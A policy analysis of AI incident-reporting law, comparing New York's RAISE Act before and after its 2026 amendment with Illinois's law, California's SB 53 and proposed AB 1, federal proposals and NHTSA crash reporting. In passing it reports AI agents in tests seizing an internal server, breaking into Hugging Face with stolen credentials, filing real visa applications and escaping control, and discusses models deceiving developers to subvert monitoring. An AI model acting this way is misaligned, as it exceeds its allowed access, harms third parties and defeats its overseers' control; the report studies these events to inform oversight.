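In June 2025, New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act (RAISE Act), which contained a broader reporting duty than California's, but it gave up most of that duty within a year. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the original bill in December 2025 after legislative leaders agreed to replace much of its text through a separate bill, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. She signed the replacement on 27 March 2026, according to AI Law Wiki's *New York RAISE Act Amendments S8828 2026*. The replacement takes effect on 1 January 2027, so no company has yet had to report under it. The original was due to take effect 90 days after signing, so it seems to have been formally in force for about a week in March 2026.

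### The safety incident in the December 2025 version

The original bill, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), required large developers to report every "safety incident". Any known case of critical harm was a safety incident. Four other kinds of event counted if they gave "demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm":

- a frontier model acting autonomously, other than at a user's request
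- the theft, malicious use, accidental release or escape of a model's weights, or unauthorised access to them
- a critical failure of technical or administrative controls
- unauthorised use of a frontier model

The list closely resembles the one in SB 1047, the California bill Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024. Critical harm meant the death or serious injury of at least 100 people, or at least $1 billion in damage. It had to result from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or from a model acting without meaningful human intervention in a way that would be a serious enough crime if a human did it.

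For the four listed events, this was a risk threshold. Suppose an agent that a developer uses to test software started copies of itself on rented servers without being asked, and the copies began probing other companies' networks. The developer would probably have had to report the event. An agent that tidied an engineer's folders without being asked would also be acting autonomously, but that would hardly be evidence of a greater risk of mass casualties.

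### Stolen weights under both versions

A developer's security team notices an unusual transfer from a storage server at 9 a.m. on a Monday. At 3 p.m. on Tuesday, the team confirms from the logs that an intruder has copied all the weights of an unreleased model. The theft has hurt nobody so far, but the company had found in its own tests that the model, without its safeguards, could give expert help in making a biological weapon.

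Under the December version, the company would probably have had to report the theft by 3 p.m. on Friday. Its list of incidents included theft of weights, and the test results were good evidence of an increased risk, since a thief can remove the safeguards through training. If Monday's alert had given the company reasonable grounds to believe the weights had been stolen, the deadline would have been 9 a.m. on Thursday. The report would have gone to the attorney general and the state's Division of Homeland Security and Emergency Services.

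The company would have had one fairly good argument against reporting. The December version attributed harm by "an intervening human actor", such as a thief, to the developer only if the developer's activities were a substantial factor, the person's conduct was a foreseeable and probable consequence of them, and better design, security or safety protocols could reasonably have prevented or mitigated it. A developer with excellent security could have argued that nobody could reasonably have stopped a foreign spy agency, so whatever the spies did with the model would not count as critical harm, and the theft had not increased the risk of such harm. Reporting would also have come close to admitting that the security had been inadequate. A court might well have rejected the argument, because it would have excused developers from reporting the most dangerous thefts.

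Under the amended version, a developer does not have to report an intruder's theft of model weights unless it results in death or bodily injury. The New York State Senate's *Definitions* (2026) sets this condition in one of its four descriptions of a critical safety incident, which are the same as those in California's SB 53. The description that covers deception does not apply, because the intruder, rather than the model, deceived the company. It might apply if the model had copied its own weights and hidden this from its developer.

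The company could therefore lawfully wait to notify New York until someone used the stolen model to injure a person. But it could not publicly claim that its weights had never left its servers, because the amending bill, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, prohibits materially false or misleading statements about how a developer manages catastrophic risk.

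### What the amendment removed and widened

| | Signed in December 2025 | As amended in March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Stolen weights | If there is demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm | If death or bodily injury results |
| Autonomous behaviour or failed controls | If there is demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm | No such categories, but loss of control counts if it causes death or bodily injury |
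| Unauthorised use | If there is demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm | No separate category |
| Deception of the developer | No separate category | If it subverts controls or monitoring and demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk, outside an evaluation designed to elicit it |
| Who must report | Developers that have spent over $100 million on computing to train frontier models | All frontier developers |
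| Recipient | Attorney general and Division of Homeland Security and Emergency Services | A new office in the Department of Financial Services |
| Maximum penalty | $10 million, then $30 million for later violations | $1 million, then $3 million, for large frontier developers only |

The amendment widened the law in some respects. The casualty threshold for the most severe harm fell from at least 100 people to more than 50, and a model that evades control can now cause such harm even if its conduct would not be a crime. But the amendment shortened the list of crimes that count. If an AI agent running a factory's machines set fire to the plant and caused $1.2 billion in damage, the December version would have treated this as critical harm, provided a human who did the same would have committed arson. The amended version lists only cyberattacks, murder, assault, extortion and theft, so the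 fire would count only if the agent had also evaded control.

The lower penalties matter most for companies that spend heavily before they earn much. Before the amendment, a start-up that had spent $150 million training a frontier model and had annual revenue of $20 million could have faced a $10 million penalty for a missed report. It still has to report, but the attorney general can no longer seek a penalty from it under the Act because its revenue is below $500 million. The amendment also removed the attorney general's power under the Act to seek court orders, such as one compelling a developer to report.

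Neither version has a separate clause on models that another company has modified. The December version came closer, because it counted a smaller model trained on a frontier model's outputs as a frontier model if its compute cost exceeded $5 million. The amended version has no such rule.

Suppose a developer publishes its model's weights, a start-up retrains the model to remove its refusals, and the modified model escapes control and injures somebody. The start-up is probably not a frontier developer, because the definition refers to the computing power that "the person has used", and retraining uses little. The original developer must report incidents "pertaining to" its frontier models, but it could argue that the modified model is no longer its own. The new office could settle the question by rule. If it doesn't, each company may reasonably conclude that the other is responsible for reporting.

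### When the 72 hours start

The amended Act's section on incident reports, the New York State Senate's *Reporting* (2026), gives developers 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, compared with 15 days in California. The 72 hours start when the developer determines that an incident has occurred or learns facts "sufficient to establish a reasonable belief" that one has. Fisher Phillips' *New York governor signs sweeping AI safety law* mentions only the determination. A company relying on that summary might report two weeks late if its engineers had good reason to believe on 6 May that an incident had occurred, but a committee did not confirm it until 20 May.

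The company might argue that the word "or" lets it choose either starting point. This argument is unlikely to succeed because it would make the reasonable-belief test pointless. The test is also objective, so a company cannot delay the start of the reporting period by declining to draw the obvious conclusion. This is an advantage over the EU's Article 73, under which a slow internal review might delay the date of awareness.

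Lawmakers had to fight for both the reporting deadline and the condition that triggers it. Hochul's proposal would have given developers 15 days and required a report only once an incident had definitely happened, according to Route Fifty's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs* (2025).

How much the shorter period matters depends on the type of incident. For stolen weights, the 72-hour deadline makes little difference because the threshold causes almost all of the delay. In the earlier example of a theft under California's law, a thief copies a model's weights on 10 March, and the developer learns on 1 September that somebody has used them to injure a guard. California's report is due by 16 September, 190 days after the theft, and New York's is due by 4 September, 178 days after it. The December version of New York's act would probably have made the report due by 13 March.

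The reporting deadline matters more when the danger is still present. If an agent used in 800 hospitals ignores an order to stop and a patient is injured as a result, twelve more days to report leave a lot of time for the same thing to happen at another hospital. A model that has deceived its developer in a way that shows increased catastrophic risk may also still be running, and in that case the report can arrive before anybody is hurt. Three days is not long to judge whether a risk has "materially increased", but the first report needs only a short statement, and the developer may amend it.

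The amended Act copies California's rule that a developer must alert a suitable authority within 24 hours if an incident poses imminent danger to people. In both states, the rule covers only events that already meet the definition of an incident.

### The office in the Department of Financial Services

Reports will go to the Office of Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust (DIGIT), within the state agency that regulates banks and insurers. Hochul announced the office's first full-time employee in September (Spangler, *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*, 2026). Marc Gilman, previously head of compliance at the AI security company Theta Lake, became deputy director. On 17 November, Attorney General Letitia James announced a separate unit to enforce the Act (EconoTimes, *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act*,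 2026).

Large frontier developers must register with DIGIT by 1 January 2027 and pay a proportionate share of its running costs. DIGIT will publish a list of registered developers. A company that fails to register can be liable for $1,000 a day. Large frontier developers must also send DIGIT summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, either every three months or on another schedule that DIGIT agrees to. In California, the developer can set the alternative schedule itself.

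DIGIT's most important power is to make rules. The amending bill lets it "consider additional reporting or publication requirements", and one example the bill gives is information after a critical safety incident. DIGIT could therefore require a follow-up report on causes, which neither New York's law nor California's currently requires.

DIGIT might even be able to require reports of stolen weights that have not yet hurt anybody. It could not change the statutory definition of a critical safety incident, but it could create a separate duty to report thefts, on the ground that this would "facilitate safety and transparency". A developer would object that lawmakers deliberately replaced a definition that covered such thefts, and that an office cannot restore that coverage through a separate duty. This objection has some force, but DIGIT's power is broad and its listed examples are expressly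 not exhaustive. The findings in the amending bill also support such a rule, since they describe incident reports as a way to inform authorities of "ongoing and emerging risks".

From January 2028, DIGIT must produce an annual report with anonymised, aggregated information about the incidents it has reviewed, along with any changes to the law it recommends. Individual incident reports are exempt from the state's public records law. The December version had no such exemption, though general protections for trade secrets might have kept much of their content private.

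DIGIT can share reports with other government bodies and must consider passing them to the attorney general. *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation* (Narayan, 2026) proposes sending them to other states through a secure platform that financial regulators already use. As in California, a developer may be able to follow an equivalent federal rule instead of the state's, but it must then send New York a copy of every incident report that the federal rule requires.

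### Why New York adopted California's definition

*New York Governor Kathy Hochul signs RAISE Act to regulate AI safety* (Ha, 2025) reports that Hochul sought to scale the bill back after the technology industry lobbied against it. MultiState says she reportedly threatened to veto the bill or replace its whole text with California's law. She and the bill's author, Assemblymember Alex Bores, negotiated a final compromise that used much of California's text but kept several of the legislature's provisions.

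The governor wrote on X that New York was "setting the national standard for strong, sensible AI regulation". Tech:NYC, an industry group, praised her proposal for DIGIT in January as a "clear, consistent framework" (Tech:NYC (2026)). Because the two states' laws match, developers can use one procedure to decide whether an incident is reportable, and since both states request the same four items on their forms, developers can send the same text to both.

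But because the definitions match, New York will not receive reports of the incidents that California's law leaves out. Under the December version, a developer that lost its model weights might have had to tell New York but not California, and New York could then have warned California. The burden of applying a second definition seems small by comparison, since it would have fallen on only a handful of large companies.

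Bores nevertheless welcomed the deal, calling it "a major victory in what will soon be a national fight" to gain AI's benefits and protect Americans from its worst harms, according to News-Photos-Features' *In Defiance of Trump EO, NYS Governor Hochul Signs Legislation Regulating AI*. The New York State Senate's *Landmark AI Safety Bill Signed Into Law*, an announcement by the bill's Senate sponsor, Andrew Gounardes, lists what New York adds to California's law, including the new office, more detailed safety plans and wider access to incident reports. These are real gains, but they do not make any more incidents reportable unless DIGIT uses its rule-making power.

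A White House official told Spangler in September that "a patchwork of conflicting state laws" would undermine American innovation. New York weakened that complaint by adopting California's definition, but the threat of federal pre-emption remains.

### Illinois

Illinois has since adopted the same definition. Governor J.B. Pritzker signed its law on 6 July 2026, and it takes effect on the same day as New York's, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, a developer must report to both the state's emergency management agency and its attorney general within 72 hours. This period starts only when the developer learns enough facts to reasonably believe an incident has occurred, which avoids the ambiguity in New York's "or". The penalties are the same as New York's. The law encourages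 but does not require developers to report incidents with models below the computing threshold.

Illinois is the first state to require independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028. The auditors must check compliance with the section on safety frameworks and transparency, but the duty to report incidents is in another section, so they would not directly check whether a developer had reported everything it should. However, each framework must describe how the developer identifies and responds to critical safety incidents, and the developer must follow it. An auditor who examined that process properly could find an incident that the company had wrongly decided not to report.

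## Proposals to lower the threshold

Within five months of the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI, California's governor and a leading state legislator had each proposed a wider reporting duty than SB 53's. All three wanted to cover events like those of 2026, but their wording differed, and the difference matters most for the warning signs that came before the attack. On 5 July, six days before its agents broke into Hugging Face, OpenAI found that they had taken over an internal server. A duty meant to give early warning should cover that event as well as the break-in.

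### OpenAI's request

On 21 August 2026, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, a law it had once opposed. OpenAI was the first major AI company to call for changes, as Constantin reports in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (2026). It wanted the law to cover models still in training or evaluation, and to require developers to monitor those models for potential serious incidents. It defined such incidents as conduct that "could bypass a third party's security controls" and compromise that party's confidential information.

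The word "could" makes this a risk threshold. If agents obtained a working password to a hospital's records and the developer stopped them before they used it, the event would probably count. The Hugging Face attack would clearly count, since the agents used stolen credentials and downloaded private code.

The "third party" wording would exclude many incidents, though. The server that the agents took over on 5 July belonged to OpenAI, so OpenAI's definition would probably have covered the attack but not this warning. OpenAI also asked for stronger protections throughout a model's development, to stop models from getting around internal security controls. That would require companies to prevent such events, but would not require them to report those that still occur.

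OpenAI's definition also requires a threat to confidential information. In October, Anthropic disclosed that a model it was testing had filed 20 incomplete visa applications on a live State Department website (Hoefer, 2026, *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*). The model was supposed to fill in a practice copy of the form, but the copy failed to load, so it found the real one. Nobody processed the applications, and the department said its systems were never compromised. The definition would not make this incident reportable because, although the model left its test and acted on a government system, it apparently bypassed no security control and exposed no confidential information. More worryingly, a company might try to use the same wording to avoid reporting an agent that shut down a water utility's pumps without touching any data.

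OpenAI's emphasis on training and evaluation is slightly misleading. SB 53 already applies once a developer has begun to train a frontier model, and the Hugging Face attack fell below its threshold mainly because it caused too little harm. Extending the law to models in training would therefore change little unless lawmakers also removed the harm requirement. OpenAI's definition would remove it for some events. The monitoring duty would add to the law, because SB 53's reporting deadline starts to run only when a developer discovers an incident.

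### Executive Order N-9-26 and the November report

Governor Gavin Newsom signed *Executive Order N-9-26* on 18 September. It gave California's Government Operations Agency until 16 November to recommend changes to the state's AI safety laws, in consultation with Cal OES and national experts. The agency had to consider redefining critical safety incidents to cover "a range of loss-of-control incidents", including those that large developers had recently disclosed. It also had to consider on-site inspections by independent organisations, outside verification of companies' safety documents, and a "kill switch" for frontier models.

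Newsom could not change SB 53 by executive order, but his wording provides a useful test for any amendment. A definition that covers the recent incidents cannot require an injury, because none of them is known to have injured anybody. It must also define "loss of control" to include more than escapes, because the model had not broken out of its sandbox in the three cases that Anthropic found in its logs.

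One of those cases also involved a model that Anthropic said was not a frontier model. To include it, lawmakers would have to change both which models and which incidents SB 53 covers.

Rules drafted from past incidents may miss the next serious one if it is of a different kind. If a human intruder copies a model's weights, for example, most people would not say that the developer has lost control of the model. Neither the governor's phrase nor OpenAI's clearly covers such a theft, and SB 53 makes it reportable only after somebody is hurt. The events of 2026 gave California's lawmakers no new reason to reconsider that condition.

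The agency's report, *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, came out on 18 November. Its advisers were Jason Goldman, a former White House chief digital officer, and the academics Gillian Hadfield, Alondra Nelson and Rob Reich. The Governor of California's summary of the recommendations covers the reporting threshold only with the phrase "Expand safety incident reporting". The same recommendation would require companies to have independently verified procedures for shutting down their models, and would let the state order an immediate shutdown in an emergency.

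Combining these powers makes reports more useful, because an authority that learns of a dangerous model could act on the information. It also gives companies a stronger motive to decide that an event falls below the threshold. Under SB 53, a report leads at most to questions from Cal OES, whereas under a combined system it could stop a training run worth hundreds of millions of dollars.

### AB 1, the ASSURE Act

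Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who had questioned Cal OES about the Hugging Face attack in August, introduced AB 1 on 7 December. According to her office's *The AI Safety Standards, Uniform Review, and Enforcement (ASSURE) Act* (2026), she introduced the bill because it is unclear whether any incident of the past year met SB 53's threshold, so most of what the public knows comes from companies' voluntary reports.

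The bill would change nearly every part of the duty. The computing threshold in the table comes from *RTFB*, a commentary on the bill (Mowshowitz, 2026).

| | SB 53 | AB 1 as introduced |
|---|---|---|
| Computing used to train a frontier model | More than 10^26 operations | 10^25 operations |
| Large frontier developer | Annual revenue above $500 million | More than $100 million a year spent on frontier AI research and development |
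| Loss of control | Reportable if it causes death or bodily injury | Wider, to include the incidents of summer 2026 |
| Ordinary deadline | 15 days | 24 hours |
| Deadline if lives are at imminent risk | 24 hours | 1 hour |
| What Cal OES can do | Review reports and pass them on | Also issue emergency orders |

Bauer-Kahan's office says the new definition includes "recent loss-of-control incidents from this past summer", but which incidents it covers will depend on the bill's wording. If it counts any action outside the environment that the developer assigned to a model, it will cover the server takeover, the Hugging Face attack and the visa applications. If it requires a model to defeat a security control, it probably won't cover the visa applications, or Anthropic's three cases if the model simply used an internet connection that somebody had left open. The first wording seems better because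 engineers can usually establish where a model acted more quickly than they can agree on whether anyone had lost control of it. The office's summary mentions no change to the rule on stolen weights.

The lower computing threshold matches the EU's, so models that today fall under the EU duty but not California's would come under both. According to SB 53's findings, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), models from smaller companies or behind the frontier may come to pose significant catastrophic risk, which may require more legislation.

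The 24-hour deadline would have made little difference to the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI connected the attack to its own tests on 20 July and announced its role on 21 July, the day a report would have been due. The deadline would have mattered more for the server takeover. If AB 1 had covered that event, OpenAI would have had to report it by 6 July, giving Cal OES perhaps a day to ask whether the tests should resume before they did on 7 July.

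Under SB 53, the state could only have asked OpenAI to hand over the agents' logs or keep the tests switched off. AB 1 would let the state issue emergency orders to contain a critical safety incident or disclose information relevant to one, so it could have ordered OpenAI to do either. The state might still not have understood the danger in time, since OpenAI's own leaders apparently did not.

The one-hour rule gives developers time to alert the authorities but not to investigate. For example, a developer that learns an agent is changing drug doses at a hospital and ignoring orders to stop can reasonably be expected to call the authorities within the hour, but not to know by then how many patients are affected. The rule will work only if companies can report what they suspect and correct it later without being penalized for mistakes.

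AB 1 would also require developers to assess a frontier model for catastrophic risk before using it internally, as well as before releasing it. State-assigned evaluators would work inside the large developers, giving the state a source of information besides the companies' own reports.

The bill has strong political support. The Assembly's speaker, Robert Rivas, is a co-author, and Attorney General Rob Bonta is a co-sponsor. Several OpenAI employees have praised it, according to Mowshowitz, who also endorses it but expects lawmakers to fix some technical problems. The legislative session starts in earnest on 4 January 2027, according to White's *California state lawmakers introduce 2027 AI safety bills*. Newsom will have left office before a final version is ready, so the governor-elect, Xavier Becerra, will decide whether to sign it. A bill signed in autumn 2027 would ordinarily take effect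 in January 2028, unless lawmakers pass it as an urgent measure.

Senator Josh Becker's companion bill, SB 27, would add a monthly public report on each developer's models and on how it divides its computing resources between safety research and making models more capable. Independent evaluators would verify these reports. Such reports could also cover small incidents that don't justify a notice within 24 hours.

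### Congress and the White House

The most direct proposal in Congress appears to be the AI Incident Reporting Act, H.R. 9477. PYMNTS's *House Bill Would Require Frontier AI Developers to Report Dangerous Activity* (2026) describes a House bill, evidently the same one, that was introduced on 25 June and would require frontier AI developers to report their models' dangerous capabilities.

A duty to report capabilities applies when a developer's tests show, for example, that a new model can break into well-defended networks, even if the model has not attacked anyone. A 2025 draft of California's SB 53 included a similar duty, which made it reportable when a model first reached a danger threshold. Such a report about OpenAI's research model could have given the government advance notice that the company was going to test a model that was unusually good at hacking. But it would not have revealed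 that the agents had reached the internet. The visa applications would not have been reportable as a capability either, since filling in a web form is not a dangerous skill.

The House bill has little time left, because any bill that has not become law when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse. Eleven AI bills cleared committee over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by 17 September, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026). One measure would require developers of advanced AI to report incidents and undergo outside audits.

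The White House has moved faster, but without a statute. In October its new Super Intelligence Force, a task force on advanced AI, told developers to immediately disclose "incidents involving their models" and repair any resulting damage. It put Emil Michael, an under secretary at the Department of War, in charge of designing a process for companies to report breaches, hacks and other incidents to federal officials. The next day the standards agency NIST, the National Security Agency and the cybersecurity agency CISA published voluntary practices for handling incidents during training, Hoefer writes.

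Read literally, the phrase "incidents involving their models" sets the widest threshold anyone has proposed, covering even a chatbot that went offline for ten minutes. It is also the weakest in practice, because a task force cannot fine a company for ignoring a statement. Companies may still comply because they want government contracts and good relations with the White House, but they will have to guess which incidents the government wants reported.

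### How a federal standard could replace state reports

SB 53 lets Cal OES designate by regulation a federal law, regulation or guidance document as an alternative to California's reporting rules, if its incident-reporting standards are substantially equivalent to California's or stricter. A developer that declares it will follow the federal standard then counts as complying with California's duty for as long as it meets that standard. If it fails to meet the federal standard, it also violates SB 53.

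Because Cal OES can designate guidance documents, California could in principle make a voluntary federal standard enforceable. For example, Michael's process might produce a guidance document with a voluntary three-day deadline for reporting everything SB 53 covers. The federal government could not fine a company for ignoring it, but California's attorney general could seek a penalty if Cal OES had designated the document and the company had declared that it would follow it.

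California might receive fewer reports, however, because the federal document does not have to require companies to send anything to the state. New York's amended RAISE Act avoids this problem by requiring developers to send the state copies of their federal reports.

If California adopted AB 1 and required developers to report escapes within 24 hours even when no one was injured, a federal rule copied from the current SB 53 would no longer be substantially equivalent to California's, though it might still meet New York's requirements.

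These clauses let states choose to accept a federal standard, whereas pre-emption would remove that choice. A draft bill from a bipartisan pair of House members would require large developers to address and disclose catastrophic risks. It would also bar states for three years from making or enforcing laws "targeting the development of AI models", according to Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*. The ban would probably cover SB 53's reporting duty and AB 1. A state could argue that a duty to report an attack on an outside company concerns a model's actions rather than its development, but this would be harder to argue for escapes during training.

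Whether pre-emption would weaken reporting depends on what replaces the state laws. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation objected to making even SB 53 the national rule. The group's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) points out that the law has no systematic way to verify compliance, and that enforcement depends on media reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. A federal law that required disclosure but not incident reporting would be weaker still.

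The state laws remain in force for now. Congress has not passed a law to pre-empt them, and White describes it as seemingly unable to compromise on AI rules. In December 2025 the president ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court, but an executive order cannot repeal a state statute.

### Too many reports

The best-known objection to a low threshold is that minor reports will bury the important ones, as *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* warned. Figures from 2026 suggest that a well-drafted definition would avoid this problem. According to the state's lawsuit, OpenAI told investigators that it lost control of agents in tests more than 80 times. If five large developers each reported 80 such events a year, Cal OES would receive 400 reports, or about eight a week, which a small team could read in full.

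A looser definition could easily produce a very large number of reports. AI agents often take small steps that nobody asked for, such as opening the wrong folder or retrying a blocked command. Hospital researchers have estimated that near misses are up to 300 times as common as harmful events. If these small steps were 300 times as common as losses of control, the same five companies would file 120,000 reports a year. The total would also depend on how the rule counts incidents. About 700 agents joined the attack on Hugging Face, and a rule that treated each agent's conduct as a separate incident would produce about 700 reports of that one attack.

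Tiered reporting is the natural solution. A developer might have to report within 24 hours if a model entered an outside system, took administrator control of an internal one or disabled its monitoring. It could list lesser events, such as a blocked attempt to reach the internet, in a periodic summary. In California, this list could go in the summaries of risk assessments for internal use that large developers must already send Cal OES regularly. Developers would still have to judge borderline cases, but a wrong judgement would delay a report by a few months instead of suppressing it.

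Ziosi and colleagues give another reason to collect more than the most severe cases. They describe SB 53 as a way out of an "evidence dilemma", where acting too early can lock in ineffective policies and waiting can leave society exposed to serious risks. A law meant to produce evidence about AI risks does not work very well if its threshold excludes almost all incidents. They conclude that California will need to ensure that the government receives enough information on serious incidents.

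### Cost and legal exposure

Writing the reports would be a small burden for a large developer. If each of 80 reports took 40 hours, the total would be 3,200 hours a year, less than two full-time jobs, at a company that spends over $100 million a year on research. The burden would be greater for a smaller company brought in by the lower computing threshold, though it would probably have fewer agents running and fewer incidents to report.

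The deadline is a more serious concern. In the first 24 hours, the engineers who can explain an incident are also the ones who need to stop it. Trade groups already complained in 2025 that companies might not know all the facts within 15 days. That supports requiring a short first notice and a fuller account later, but it is a weak reason to leave the authority uninformed while an incident continues.

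Different reporting rules across states would add to companies' work. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) counts three states with frontier-AI laws that cover incident reporting, and New York and Illinois copied California's definition. If AB 1 passes and those two states don't make the same change, a company could have 24 hours to report an event to California that the others don't require it to report. This is inconvenient, but the company could send them the same report it had already written for California.

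Companies have more to fear from lawsuits, because a report is a dated, written account of a failure. Attorney General Bonta, who enforces SB 53, is also suing OpenAI over the events of 2026. SB 53 exempts incident reports from public records requests, but it does not prohibit the attorney general from using them against the company that filed them. Given a broad definition, a lawyer who considers this risk will advise the company to report as little as the wording allows.

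Lawmakers could bar the state from using a report as evidence in a penalty case, while leaving it free to prove the same facts from logs and witnesses. NASA's aviation scheme offers stronger protection. Full immunity for anything a company reports would go too far, because a developer could escape responsibility for a reckless test by reporting it promptly. Employees also need protection, because they may be the only people outside the legal department who know about an unreported incident. SB 53 protects some of them, and AB 1 would strengthen those protections.

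### Leaks and less testing

Incident reports can help attackers. When OpenAI's agents took over the internal server, they used a flaw in another company's software. A detailed report the next day might have described how to attack every other customer of that company before a fix was available. Shorter deadlines increase this risk because they give companies less time to fix flaws before reporting them.

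California's confidentiality rules help and already go quite far. Even the versions of reports that reach the legislature and the governor may omit what companies call trade secrets, according to CalMatters (2025). But these rules do not stop a hacker from breaking into a state agency, so it is safer to keep the dangerous details out of the first notice. Cal OES needs to know on the first day that agents took over a server, whether they are still active and whether anyone else is at risk, but it does not need the commands they used.

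A low threshold may discourage testing. A company that runs many difficult tests and examines the logs will find more incidents than one that does neither, so it will file more reports and look less safe. Anthropic found its three cases only because it chose to search about 141,000 logs. Under AB 1, each discovery could start a 24-hour deadline and expose the company to an emergency order, so its lawyers might question the need for such a search. A federal duty to report dangerous capabilities would create a similar incentive, since a developer that never tests whether its model can help make a biological weapon has no result to report.

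Companies may have reasons not to look for incidents even without a duty to report them, as the reported resistance inside OpenAI to a wider investigation suggests. A lower reporting threshold could make them more reluctant to look.

The best reply is to require companies to look for problems. AB 1's compulsory risk assessments would do this in part, because a developer could not avoid a bad result by skipping the assessment. OpenAI's proposed monitoring duty would do more, particularly if it covered internal systems as well as attacks on third parties. A developer that failed to check its agents' logs would then break the law even if it knew of no incident to report.

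## What crash reports and medical-device reports have yielded

The argument over reporting thresholds for AI developers has relied largely on guesses about what the reports would contain, but American regulators already receive incident reports on two kinds of AI product. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) has collected mandatory crash reports on automated driving since 2021. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has collected reports on medical devices for decades, and some of those devices now use AI. Both agencies use the reports to look for faults in particular products, but neither can tell from the reports alone how often the products fail.

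### The Standing General Order on automated driving

NHTSA's Standing General Order binds 106 named companies that make or operate vehicles with automation, according to the agency's renewal notice, *Agency Information Collection Activities; Submission to the Office of Management and Budget* (2026). The order covers automated driving systems, which do all the driving at least under certain conditions, as in a driverless taxi, and Level 2 driver assistance, which steers and controls the speed while a human driver watches the road.

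The current version, NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), took effect on 16 June 2025. It applies to crashes on public roads if the system was on at any time in the 30 seconds before impact. The reporting deadline depends on the technology and on the result of the crash.

| Result of the crash | Automated driving system | Level 2 driver assistance |
|---|---|---|
| Death, transport to hospital, an airbag deployment, or impact with a pedestrian, cyclist or motorcyclist | 5 days | 5 days |
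| A vehicle towed away | 5 days | No report |
| Property damage above $1,000 | 15th of the next month | No report |
| Less damage, if the automated vehicle hit something or was the only vehicle involved | 15th of the next month | No report |
| Less damage in other cases | No report | No report |

If a driverless taxi scrapes a parked car and does $400 of damage, its operator must report the crash by the 15th of the next month. The operator doesn't have to report a crash in which a human driver backs into the taxi at a red light and does the same amount of damage.

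A company does not have to decide whether the automation caused a crash before reporting it. If a drunk driver runs a red light, hits a driverless taxi and is hospitalized, the taxi's operator must report the crash within five days. Many reports are therefore uninformative about the automation, but companies have much less room to dispute whether they must report than under the EU's Article 73, which requires a likely causal link. The 30-second rule also covers crashes in which the system hands control back to the driver just before impact.

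The reporting period starts when the company receives notice of the crash. Notice can come from any source, such as a news article or a lawsuit, and counts even if the company has not verified it, so a slow internal review cannot delay the deadline. The maximum penalty is $27,874 per violation per day, up to about $139 million for a related series of violations. A report 150 days late could cost a company up to $4.2 million, whereas SB 53 caps its penalty at $1 million per violation.

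### How NHTSA raised its threshold

The order originally had a much lower threshold for automated driving systems. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), a study for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), describes a report about a vehicle that scraped its underside while turning into a parking lot. Companies had to report the most serious crashes within a day and file a report every month even if nothing had happened.

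The 2025 amendment dropped the one-day deadline and the empty monthly reports, and added the $1,000 test. NHTSA explains that it reviewed thousands of reports and found those on minor collisions less likely to contain anything it could act on. It also wanted to reduce the burden on companies.

NHTSA thus started with a broad reporting requirement and narrowed it later. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* recommended the reverse. Starting broad gave the agency four years of minor reports, which it could use to judge what it would lose by raising the threshold. Cal OES has no such evidence about AI incidents below SB 53's threshold.

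The amendment also made trends harder to follow, because a fall in reports after June 2025 could mean that vehicles became safer or that fewer minor crashes had to be reported. Waymo (2025), the largest American operator of driverless taxis, had to explain the change in the release notes for its crash data.

NHTSA now expects about 9,100 first reports a year, 5,425 on automated driving systems and 3,704 on driver assistance. It estimates that each takes about two hours to prepare. Including updates, this comes to 19,208 hours a year for the whole industry, or about ten full-time jobs, at a cost of $2.4 million. An AI agent's escape would take longer to describe than a minor crash, but the estimate suggests that a fixed form can keep the work manageable even with a fairly low threshold.

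The reports are also public, but California's and New York's AI incident reports will not be. NHTSA publishes them every month, without personal information. Companies can ask it to withhold only three items: the version of the automation, whether the vehicle was operating within the conditions it was designed for, and the written account of the crash. Withholding the written account is a large exception because it is often the only place where a reader can learn what the vehicle did.

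NHTSA calls the order an "early-warning mechanism", and it seems to work as one. For example, the agency began investigating whether Tesla's Full Self-Driving, a driver-assistance system, breaks traffic laws. It based the investigation on 62 complaints, 4 media reports and 14 reports under the order. The small share of mandatory reports is understandable, because a car that runs a red light without hitting anything does not meet the threshold. In 2026 the agency declined requests to add near misses, again because of the burden.

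### Why the reports give no crash rate

NHTSA's crash-reporting order doesn't require companies to report how many vehicles they operate or how far those vehicles travel. On its data page, *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting*, the agency warns that it has not adjusted the crash counts for mileage.

For July 2021 to December 2024, the IIHS study identified 89 crashes of Waymo vehicles that seemed serious enough for a person to report to the police, 50 of vehicles from Cruise, which has since closed its driverless programme, and 10 of vehicles from Zoox. Zoox's lower count could reflect a better system or just a much smaller fleet. Only Waymo publishes its driverless mileage, so IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) concludes that nobody can know how often the other companies' vehicles crash.

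Some crashes appear in more than one report. Teoh and colleagues found that 1,692 records on highly automated vehicles described only 977 separate incidents, so counting the records would have overstated the number of incidents by 73%. Cruise and its owner, General Motors, both had to report each Cruise crash, and a contractor that supplied Waymo's test drivers filed its own reports alongside Waymo's. The 2025 amendment generally requires only one company to report each crash.

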